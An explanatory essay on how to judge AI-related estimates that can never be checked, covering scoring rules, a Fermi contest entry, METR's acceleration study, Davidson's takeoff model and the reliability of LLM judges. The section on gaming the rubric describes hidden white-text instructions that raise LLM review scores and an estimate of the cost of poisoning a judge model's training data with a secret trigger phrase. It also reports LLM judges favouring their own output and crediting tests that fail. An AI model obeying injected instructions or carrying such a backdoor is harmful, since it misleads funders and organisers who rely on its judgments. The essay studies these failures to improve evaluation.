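# Judging Quantitative Estimates About AI That Can Never Be Checked Against an Answer

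## Why can some estimates about AI never be checked?

An unresolvable estimate is an estimate of a quantity whose true value people will never observe, or will observe too late to reward the estimator. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) produces many of them, such as estimates of how many years of work researchers have put into the field since the 1950s, how much faster AI research moves because researchers now use AI, and how quickly AI will go from doing a fifth of the world's mental work to doing all of it. Many of these are Fermi estimates, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, which are rough figures made by multiplying or adding simpler guesses. Contests give prizes for them, funders commission them, and at least one AI company has written a safety threshold that depends on one.

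Someone therefore has to judge which of these estimates are good without knowing the answer. Economists and computer scientists call this problem information elicitation without verification. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding people whose reports can't be checked. Contest judging, expert review and engineering offer other approaches. All of these are substitutes for scoring estimates against the answer, which is simpler but possible only when an answer arrives.

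### Scoring a forecast that resolves

A forecasting question resolves when its true answer becomes known. An organiser can then pay each forecaster according to how well her probabilities turned out. The obvious formula, paying in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened, can reward her for claiming more confidence than she has. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a forecaster called Skylar, who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and a 10% chance of rain. If she reports those figures, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she reports sun with certainty, it is 0.70.

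A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so the organiser pays a fixed sum minus the score. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80%, she expects a loss of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she reports 95% instead, she expects to lose 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *g* expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*) + (*g* − *p*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when she reports what she believes.

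The idea extends from yes-or-no questions to quantities. A forecaster who gives a range of possible values is in effect giving, for every point on the scale, a probability that the true value lies below it. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared errors of all these probabilities, and *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes it as an extension of the Brier score. If a forecaster names a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the true value, so someone who says 1.7 million when the answer is 1.2 million gets a penalty of 500,000.

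Lehmann advises using rules of this kind whenever the truth is available, because a forecaster's best report then does not depend on what anyone else reports, assuming she cares only about her average payment and not about risk. The rules also work when only some of the answers will be checked. If a funder asks for beliefs about ten studies and will repeat only one of them, the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly on all ten.

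The Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome, because the formula needs a 1 or a 0 for whether the event happened. The organiser can still pay a flat fee, but then a careful estimate earns the same as a careless one. Lehmann argues that if finding out more takes any effort or money, a respondent who cares only about the money does best by not finding out. Many people also care about the subject or their reputation, so the argument does not predict that every estimate made without a reward for accuracy is careless.

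The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives three main reasons for comparing forecasts with events: to track whether accuracy is improving, to find out what is going wrong, and to compare forecasting systems. Estimators who never learn the answer also get no such feedback, so they can do none of these directly.

### No record: the research that people have put into AI

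Sometimes the answer is missing because nobody counted. In February 2025 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that builds estimation tools, offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate made with the help of AI. One entrant, who writes as niplav, estimated how many researcher-years people had spent on AI. A researcher-year is one person doing research for one year.

niplav wanted the number for an argument. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, has succeeded so well that some people think no cleverer route to intelligence exists. Others think that it is enough for superhuman abilities but that smarter methods may remain undiscovered. Evidence for the stronger view would be that able people had looked for something better for 75 years and failed, and the weight of that evidence depends on how many people looked, and for how long.

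No archive holds the figure. A historian could reconstruct part of it from payrolls, doctoral theses and author lists, but only at great expense, and would still miss people who worked informally. For a contest judge, this is equivalent to the truth being inaccessible, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) groups inaccessible truths with prohibitively expensive ones.

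The estimate is a short program in Squiggle, a language that accepts a range where most languages require a single number. It begins with the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. niplav assumes 10 to 12 people attended and multiplies by 4 to 5 to include researchers who were not there, which gives about 49. The number then grows by 8% to 15% in an ordinary year. During two "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest that the program dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, it changes by −5% to +10% a year. From 2012, when deep learning took off, it grows by 15% to 40% a year. The program adds up the researchers for every year from 1956 to 2025.

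If every range is set to its middle value, the number of researchers grows from 49 in 1956 to about 345 in 1974, 390 in 1980, 7,500 in 2012 and 166,000 in 2025. That adds up to roughly 865,000 researcher-years, nearly nine tenths of them from 2012 onwards. Using the full ranges in Squiggle gives a 90% interval (a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million. The mean is about twice the middle-value sum because growth compounds, so the fastest-growing cases raise the average far more than the slowest ones lower it.

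That was niplav's second version. The first, a simpler program that niplav wrote by hand, gave a range of 380,000 to 6.3 million with a mean of 1.5 million. niplav then asked Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, for improvements, and gave the original and a list of changes to Squiggle AI, a tool that writes such programs. The changes included separate growth rates for the winters. The second version was more detailed, but its range was wider, with the top 36 times the bottom, compared with 17 times in the first.

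Only the second version would contain the true number if it were 250,000, and only the first would if it were 5.9 million. Nobody will ever supply the true number, so nobody can check which version is better. A language model gave the second version 5.8 out of 10, but that score does not measure whether the version contains the true number.

Readers can find some errors in an estimate without knowing the true answer. For the years 1994 to 2011, the program applies ordinary growth from 1980 onwards, as if the second winter had never happened, and then includes its effect again in 2012. At middle values, the count of researchers therefore falls from about 11,300 to 7,500 in the year the boom is supposed to begin. A reader can find this error in the code but cannot tell from it whether the total is too high or too low.

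### No second world: how much AI speeds up AI research

Other quantities have no observable answer, even when there are plenty of records, because they compare what happened with something that did not happen. Lehmann gives the example of an expert who advises a government on a policy. The government sees what follows from the decision it made, but never what would have followed from the other one.

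METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. These are differences in measurement, and more data could narrow them. METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Checking that estimate would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved with the same staff and computers but no AI help, which nobody can observe. METR had access to confidential evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)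 acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

An experiment can sometimes show, on a small scale, what would have happened otherwise. In early 2025 METR let experienced programmers choose their own tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR began a second round that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers returning from the first round took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

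METR (2026) does not trust those later figures. A growing number of programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI had dropped out of the comparison, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it for comparison.

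A decision already depends on this comparison. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, citing what it expects from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

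### No agreed definition: takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one level of capability to a much higher one. People argued for years over whether takeoff would be "slow" or "fast", but these terms were confusing. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that on the usual graphs a "slow" takeoff reaches any given level of AI earlier than a "fast" one, because early AI systems are already speeding up progress.

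In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring takeoff as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

The model behind that answer assumes that an AI system's ability depends on its effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson guessed that the 100% system would need between 10 times and a billion times as much effective compute as the 20% system, with 10,000 times as the best guess. In the model, two feedback loops close this gap. Investors spend more as AI looks more promising, and AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. But some tasks, such as building chip factories, cannot go faster however many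 AI researchers there are, and one parameter sets how much these tasks slow everything else. The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones. Each has a range of possible values, and a computer draws from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible futures.

Davidson's model is now out of date as a forecast. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which Alexander thought far too conservative when he reviewed the model in 2023. But its estimate of how long takeoff will last is still a good example of an estimate that would be hard to check even with perfect information about the world, because the answer depends on the definition. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but he expected businesses to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%.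 Takeoff is also longer if it starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research, rather than 20% of those in the whole economy. Even a sympathetic summary can change what is being estimated. Alexander describes a share of jobs where Davidson counts tasks, and AI might be able to do a fifth of the tasks in every job without being able to take over any job entirely.

An estimate can remain uncheckable even when its wording is precise. Davidson calls a task "readily" automatable if automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering. Observers can see which tasks firms have automated, but whether firms could have automated others, had they tried, is again a counterfactual question. Alexander was already unsure in 2023 whether AI had passed the 20% mark, and someone who cannot tell when the period started cannot measure how long it lasted.

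Differing definitions also cause problems when one estimate is used to calculate another. Astral Codex Ten quotes a sample calculation in which 20,000 high-quality researchers working on AI software take two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, to double its efficiency. niplav's program, at middle values, has about 100,000 AI researchers in 2023. The figures need not conflict, because the first counts only good researchers working on software and the second counts all AI researchers, but a modeller who used a number from one calculation in the other could be wrong by a factor of five. niplav's program prints a warning that the meaning of "AI researcher" has changed over time.

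### Too late to pay: answers that are decades away

Some questions are clearly defined and will eventually be answered, but not soon enough. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time the chance to act may have passed. An organiser could promise to pay forecasters in 2050, but few will put in much work today for such a distant reward.

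Delay also distorts the forecasts of people who do respond to the payment. Hoga and Lehmann studied questions of the form "will this happen before a given date?" A forecaster gets her score as soon as the event occurs, or at the deadline if it does not. Suppose she believes the event has a 20% chance of happening early and a 30% chance of happening late, 50% in all, and she values an early payment 1.5 times as much as the same payment later. Under the Brier score, her best report is about 55%, because the early outcome counts for more with her.

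Hoga and Lehmann then looked for this pattern among 202 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that rewards accuracy mainly with reputation points. When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if the question had a fixed date, such as an election, and 17.1% of the time if the event could come at any moment. The gap persisted after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster with herself. A general habit of expecting change too soon could produce a similar gap, and balancing topics may not remove all of that effect. Either way, forecasts of AI milestones deserve some suspicion, since most milestones have no fixed date.

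In the extreme case, the outcome that would settle an estimate also eliminates the reward for making it. Lehmann imagines a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it will have no money to pay, so the respondent loses nothing by reporting zero. The same reasoning applies to anyone a government pays to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe.

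A single estimate can have several of these problems at once, and the possible remedies differ. If the answer is far off, an organiser can look for a related question that resolves sooner. A vague term needs a stricter definition. A comparison with a world that did not happen needs an experiment, if people will still take part in one. For research that nobody counted in 1965, there is little to do except estimate.

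### What a judge may want instead

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match what happens, or help someone make a decision. When the answer becomes known, a proper scoring rule rewards both honesty and accuracy. It also rewards effort, because better information lowers the expected loss. If the answer never becomes known, a judge can no longer reward honesty, accuracy, and effort together, and has to choose among those three and usefulness to a decision.

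In niplav's case, honesty means that niplav believes the range of 150,000 to 5.4 million and did not choose it to impress a judge. Effort means that somebody did the work of finding out. QURI did not ask for much of it, since its announcement said that a creative idea could win after 20 minutes. Schemes that pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's are designed mainly to encourage honesty and effort. Accuracy means closeness to a number that nobody has, so a judge can only assess it indirectly, by testing how far the answer moves when the inputs change or by seeing how the same estimator does on questions whose answers become known.

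An estimate can be accurate without being useful. The meteorologists' working group gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. Expert reviewers, or judges with a list of criteria, can assess usefulness without knowing the true value. For niplav's estimate, they would have to decide whether 150,000 researcher-years of failing to find something better than deep learning should be any less persuasive than 5.4 million.

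## What do judges measure when they score a model by rubric?

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria, usually weighted, by which judges score entries. A judge can apply one without knowing the right answer, so it suits estimates that nobody can check. Many evaluators now use a large language model as the judge (an LLM judge) because it works faster and costs less than a panel of experts. QURI used one in its February 2025 contest. The organisers published the judge's instructions and comments, so anyone can compare niplav's program for estimating AI research effort with the scores it received.

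### How the estimate got 5.8 out of 10

QURI had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, score every entry on surprise, topic relevance, robustness and model quality. Each criterion had its own prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert evaluator of Fermi models, listed between two and seven things to consider, and asked for a score from 0 to 10, with 5 as the median. Claude answered each prompt three times, and the organisers averaged the answers. niplav's entry received these scores:

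| Criterion | Weight | Three runs | Average | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 40% | 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Topic relevance | 20% | 7.5, 7.5, 7 | 7.3 | 1.47 |
| Robustness | 20% | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 1.40 |
| Model quality | 20% | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.80 |

With equal weights the total would have been 6.4, so the extra weight on surprise cost the entry 0.6 points.

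The intended readers were the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Claude had to score surprise by how far the findings contradicted what these readers believe, and topic relevance by how much the subject matters to them. These two criteria make up 60% of the score, and both depend on the audience as much as on the model. The robustness score also depends partly on the audience, since one of its four considerations is whether the two communities accept the model's assumptions.

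No criterion required Claude to compare 1.7 million researcher-years with an outside figure. Under model quality, it had to consider whether the entrant had checked the data against established studies, which concerns the entry's contents. Only the surprise criterion mentions comparing the result itself with prior studies, and it gives more points for a larger departure from them. In all three robustness runs, Claude called the range plausible without comparing it with a count of AI researchers, AI paper authors or anything else.

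### What a reward for surprise encourages

One reader spent more than 20 minutes on the announcement without working out what QURI wanted. The reader pointed out that a surprising result earned the largest share of the marks, but it was unclear whether anyone had to believe the result, and an extreme number could mean that the model was wrong. The organisers replied that a big model is not very useful if it returns the answer you expected at the start, and that a surprising but otherwise poor model would lose marks on the other criteria and get a mediocre average.

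The weights barely support the second half of that reply. An entry that scores 10 for surprise and 3 on everything else gets 4 + 1.8 = 5.8, the same as niplav's entry. A very surprising result from a weak model can therefore tie with an expected result from a better one.

The weights also reward exaggeration. If niplav had reported a much larger number than the program gave, and this had raised the surprise score from 3.3 to 7 and cut robustness from 7 to 4, the total would have risen to about 6.7. Under a proper scoring rule, exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score, but here the expected loss depends on whether the judge notices. An honest entrant can also raise their score by looking for a question whose true answer is likely to be surprising, which is presumably what the organisers hoped for.

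The surprise score also decided who won. The organisers first announced that kairos_ had won by estimating that 12 million lives a year could be saved if everyone in the West gave a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. A participant then examined the web application that displayed the results and found a mistake in the calculations. When the organisers redid some of them, they found that an entry by dmartin80 had a much higher surprise score than they had recorded, and it became the winner. It estimated that climate migration would produce nearly 300,000 additional patents over 30 years. The organisers gave kairos_ $100 as a second prize. The participant's correction was possible because the addition of the scores, unlike the estimates, can be checked against a right answer.

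### Two errors in the program

The program's internal logic can also be checked for errors, so it offers a small test of the judge. The first error is that the number of researchers falls in 2012, because the program leaves the second AI winter out of its figures for 1994 to 2011. The 2012 calculation replaces five years of ordinary growth (about 11.4% a year at middle values) with six years of winter growth (about 2.2% a year). The 2012 figure is therefore about 0.66 (1.022⁶ ÷ 1.114⁵) times the 2011 figure.

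The same mistake produces a jump in the other direction in 1994, when the number of researchers goes from about 960 to about 1,790 in one year. Correcting the formula lowers the total by about 38,000 researcher-years, or 4%, which is far smaller than the estimate's range.

The second error is in one of the three automatic checks that niplav's program runs on itself. The check tests whether the first winter left fewer researchers in 1975 than in 1973, but the program's own formulas give more. The program applies a full year of ordinary growth in 1974 and winter growth from 1975, so the 1975 figure is 1.114 × 1.022 = 1.14 times the 1973 figure. Even with both growth rates at the bottom of their ranges, 8% and −5%, the number of researchers rises by 2.6%. The check must fail, because on average the assumed winters slow the field's growth rather than shrink it.

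None of Claude's twelve runs mentions either error. Five of the six runs on robustness and model quality credited the entry for including tests, and two of the robustness runs gave the fall in researchers during an AI winter as an example. One robustness run listed "assumes smooth transitions between periods" as a weakness of the model, copying the phrase from the program's own list of assumptions, but the transitions in 1994 and 2012 are not smooth.

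Claude also praised a function that has almost no effect on the result. It adds extra uncertainty to each year's figure, and in one run Claude called it "a sophisticated touch". By 2025 it adds a standard deviation of about seven people to a field of 166,000, and nearly all the width of the final range comes from the growth rates. In each case Claude gave credit for what the program's comments and labels described, whether or not the calculation did it.

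The prompts did not ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run the program or to calculate any year by hand. The models of late 2026, two generations newer, might well catch both errors, but with the same prompts they could also give a score without running the program or calculating a year. Correcting the program would probably have earned an entrant nothing.

### Testing a judge with planted flaws

An organiser can find out in advance what a judge misses by damaging a real entry in a known way and seeing whether the judge notices. This requires a record of the damage, but not the true answer. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, with six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. They designed 42 flaws that could be inserted into any of the proposals, such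 as inflated budgets, impossible timetables and unexplained abbreviations. A flaw counted as found only if the LLM's review criticised it or an obvious consequence of it.

The study compared three ways of reviewing. In the first, the model read the whole proposal at once, often more than 30,000 tokens (chunks of text about the length of a short word). In the second, it reviewed the proposal in groups of related sections. The third was a "council" of five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who wrote separate reviews and ranked one another's before a chair combined them. Reviewing by section found the most flaws and gave the most reliable scores. The council needed much more computing and did no better than a single reading. All three methods readily detected when a proposal did not fit the funding call but largely missed flaws of clarity. Experienced reviewers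 considered most of the model's comments valid but found that they focused more on checking compliance than on judging the proposal as a whole.

Because the proposals were confidential, Thorne and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single isolated machine, and larger models would probably find more. Their method could easily be used in a Fermi contest. An organiser could give the judge niplav's program and a corrected copy, and if both got 7 for robustness, the organiser would know that the score does not reflect errors of that kind.

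Another approach is to make the judge show its evidence. *SAGE* (2026), a system for reviewing grant applications, addresses the concern that one overall score with a fluent explanation can hide criteria the judge skipped and claims it never supported. The LLM fills in a separate record for each criterion, with a score, the evidence for it and a recommendation, which people can audit. QURI's four separate prompts did this only in part. Requiring a record of each test's output would have done more, because someone would have had to run the tests to fill it in.

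### Judges who look outside the entry

In June 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson) announced a more recent contest, whose judges must do more than read. It is run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which wants to build AI tools for weighing evidence. Entrants submit methods for using AI to investigate disputed questions, and the three test cases are the origin of COVID-19, the risk that a particle collider creates a black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The COVID-19 question is much like an unresolvable estimate. According to FLF, six independent analyses of the same evidence reached results 23 orders of magnitude apart, and no answer has yet shown which was closest.

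FLF's *Judging Criteria* has seven dimensions and no fixed weights, so judges decide how much each one counts. Judges consider whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case, whether it shows which pieces of evidence drive the conclusion, whether others could replicate it, and how well it resists people who want to mislead it. An entry can win a top prize by doing very well on a few dimensions.

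The notes for judges differ most from QURI's method. Before scoring an entry, judges are told to find out what an off-the-shelf AI research tool, or a careful investigation with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, produces on the same question. The entry has to be meaningfully better. Judges are also told to give more credit for a clear method than for polish, and to try out a tool on a question that interests them, because "usefulness shows up in use, not in the writeup."

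A judge who followed the first note would ask an AI research tool how many people have worked on AI in each decade and compare its figures with niplav's. QURI's rubric lacks this outside comparison. Running the program and printing the figure for each year would show both the jump in 1994 and the drop in 2012.

Such a baseline is itself an estimate. An entry can improve on the baseline's method and still end up further from the truth, and when the two disagree, the judge has to work out why. Judges also have limited time. FLF caps their close reading at about ten pages per entry, after which they skim and choose what to inspect. It also allows them to use AI to sort through long submissions. They will therefore miss some errors, though the entrant can't know in advance which ones.

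### How closely LLM judges agree with experts

Most studies of LLM judges test whether they give the same scores as human experts would. In 2026 the judges often do, though this depends a good deal on what the rubric covers.

LLM judges agree most with experts when the rubric is made of specific points. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond after a computer system is broken into. Three judges from different developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored each checkpoint. A security expert scored a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten attempts at each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert and the judges differed by at most one point on 98% of the checkpoints, and the judges were slightly stricter.

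Law leaves more room for opinion. In *LexRubric* (2026), the LLM judge Qwen3.6-27B gave the same verdict as a legal expert on 79% of the rubric's items, averaged over three experts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.589, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*InsightPro* (2026) comes closest to a Fermi contest, because it concerns research ideas that nobody has yet carried out. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness, without being told which systems had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and scores from a much smaller model at 0.43. Astra's scores agreed with the experts' as well as the experts' agreed with one another on every dimension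 except soundness, where the experts also agreed least.

These three figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked precisely. But soundness matters most when an estimate can never be checked, and it is the quality on which the strongest judge fell short. Of the six qualities, it is also the closest to QURI's robustness criterion.

Agreement with experts is also a limited goal, because a judge gets credit for missing the same things they miss. A human reviewer who read the summary of niplav's program and skipped the code could easily have given it 7 for robustness, and Claude's score would then have counted as accurate.

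### Noise and bias

An LLM judge can give the same entry different scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The study measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than chance. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper concludes that a single score of 9 for one answer and a single 8 for another are not reliable evidence that the first is better.

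The problem is worse when the entries are similar, as the leading entries in a contest often are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight successive attempts at each of 39 tables, and repeated the scoring twice. All three scores were identical in 68.6% of cases, but the judge picked the same best attempt or attempts all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables.

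Averaging several runs, as QURI did, is an easy way to reduce noise in the scores. If the errors in separate runs are independent, then by the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three runs raises a reliability of 0.58 to 0.81, and one of 0.77 to 0.91. The three runs on niplav's entry gave identical scores for both robustness and quality, so there was little noise to remove.

Averaging does not remove an error that every run shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of how LLMs mark essays, found that nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough to need only one run, and the other three needed two. Each judge still had its own tendency to mark too high or too low, and this barely changed when the researchers removed the randomness from its output. They concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Claude's three scores of 7 for robustness fit that description,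 because each run overlooked the same errors.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than a single large judge did. Panels work best when their members make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight LLM judges, treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

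### Long answers, model-written text and a judge's own work

LLM judges can share a well-known tendency to favour longer and more structured answers, and *SecRespond* averages three judges from different developers to reduce the effect. Averaging helps only as far as the judges differ, so a preference for length that all three share will remain in the average score. QURI's rubric encourages length more directly, because it awards marks for documentation, stated assumptions and summaries. Squiggle AI added all of these to niplav's program, and Claude gave the result 8 for quality.

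Judges also tend to prefer model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share this preference, and detects no additional preference for text from the judge's own model. Similarly, *SecRespond* finds that no judge gave noticeably higher scores to its own family of models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) did find a bias, using a more sensitive test. Twelve models judged one another's output against pass-or-fail criteria that a computer could also check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a program passes a given test. The paper measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed, then divided the judge's rate for its own output by its rate for output from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 6% of the failed criteria in its own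 output and 3% of those in unrelated models' output has a ratio of 2.

On the programming tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its verdicts were right 97% of the time, so the ratio compares two small error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to the judge in QURI's contest, had a ratio of 1.8 on programming and close to 1 on simple instructions and on medical questions with more subjective criteria. On the medical questions, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. A panel that voted by majority was less biased than its members but still somewhat biased.

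The results differ partly because they measure different things. *SecRespond* compared average scores, which hardly shift if a judge only occasionally excuses its own mistakes. But those occasional excuses matter in a contest where an error in the code is one of the few things a judge could settle for certain.

In niplav's case the judge had a connection to the entry, since niplav had asked Claude Sonnet to improve the handwritten version. We don't know whether this helped, because the organisers scored only the latest version of each entry, so the handwritten program has no score to compare. An organiser could reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different developer than the tools entrants are likely to use, though a general bias toward model-written text would remain.

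### Gaming the rubric

QURI expected some entrants to write for the judge, and warned that it would deduct marks for this. The announcement calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The penalty would usually be 10% to 40% of the score but could reach 100%, and the organisers meant it to exceed whatever the entrant had gained. It would apply to hidden instructions aimed at the judge, and to entries that scored well although people could not understand them. The organisers took a quick look, saw no sign of gaming, and penalised nobody.

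Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers as white text on a white background, which a person may not notice but which remains in the text that a program extracts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested 1,441 papers and found that a hidden instruction to review favourably raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. The reviews covered almost exactly the same strengths and weaknesses with or without the instruction, so reading the judge's comments would not have revealed the manipulation. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found much larger effects in some models, with acceptance rates of up to 100%, although many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers anyway. By 2026, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR was treating hidden instructions as research misconduct.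 An organiser can find white text fairly easily by pasting each entry into a plain text file and reading it there.

Entrants who give the judge what the rubric asks for are harder to police. Claude credited niplav's program for a test that fails, and it would presumably have credited any test with a suitable name. Entrants who read the published prompts could add tests, caveats and a list of assumptions to a weak model without breaking any rule, and people would still understand the result. If a judge has to run the tests, the added ones get no credit unless they pass.

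One entrant in the contest estimated the cost of manipulating a future model that would serve as a contest judge. The manipulation would involve getting enough text into the model's training data that it would favour any entry containing a secret phrase. The estimate was between $1,000 and $100,000, which is too much to spend on winning $300 but cheap if the same model were choosing which grants a government should fund.

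## What does paid expert review add?

Claude scored niplav's program without running it, and so gave it credit for a test that fails. An expert with enough time can run a model, follow its steps and check whether the evidence behind each input fits the question. Funders pay for this kind of review, and for many unresolvable estimates it is the closest scrutiny they get before publication. Reviewers don't know the answer either, so funders need other grounds for trusting them, such as how they reached their opinions and whether other experts would reach the same ones.

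### The form that reviewers of the takeoff model filled in

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned reviews of Davidson's takeoff model before publishing it. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is one completed review form. The first question is about which sections the reviewer read. This reviewer had closely read the summaries and the section on the compute gap, experimented with an interactive version of the model, and skimmed the rest. Reviewers then briefly summarize the report's approach in their own words. Later questions cover the report's contributions and limitations, how convincing it is, how the reviewer's own view of takeoff speed differs from its conclusions, and whether publishing it might spread dangerous information.

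The first two questions help the funder interpret the rest. The list of sections shows which parts of a long report the reviewer only skimmed, and the summary exposes misunderstandings. Such a summary would probably have revealed that Alexander mistakenly described a share of jobs where Davidson counted tasks.

The reviewer raised seven objections and graded three as high severity, two as medium and two as low. Such grades would help with niplav's program too. Leaving out the second AI winter changes the total by about 4%, so a reviewer could grade that error low. The growth rate after 2012 matters far more, because nearly nine tenths of the researcher-years come from that period. A reviewer would want to know what supports the range of 15% to 40% a year.

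### One review's main objections

One of the three high-graded objections concerned the compute gap, which is how many times more training compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do the first 20%. The reviewer called it probably the model's most important input, and argued that some of Davidson's evidence for it measures something else. The gap is supposed to be the distance between the valuable task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest, but Davidson had partly relied on how performance within a single field improves with compute, such as how much more compute a Go program needs to play like a champion than like a beginner.

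That range can be too wide, because only the best Go players earn a living from the game and most of the improvement up to their level has no economic value. It can also be too narrow, because it ignores how much harder some fields are for AI than others. The reviewer wanted Davidson to give more weight to comparisons between fields.

A similar objection applies to niplav's estimate. niplav wanted to know how many people had looked for something better than deep learning and failed, but the program counts everyone who did AI research. Many of the researchers after 2012 were working on deep learning itself, so most of the total is weak evidence of how hard people searched for alternatives.

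The reviewer also objected to how Davidson combined the evidence. Several of the figures are lower bounds, meaning the gap is at least that large, but Davidson averaged them as if they were best guesses. Suppose three lines of evidence show that the gap is at least 100, at least 1,000 and at least 10,000. If all three are right, the gap is at least 10,000. Averaging their orders of magnitude gives 1,000, which the third line of evidence rules out.

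Taking the largest bound has its own weakness, because if each bound is a rough guess, the largest is the most likely to be too high. The reviewer proposed the rule only "roughly speaking" and called the evidence from animal brains "very ungrounded". Anyone can judge this argument without knowing how long takeoff will last.

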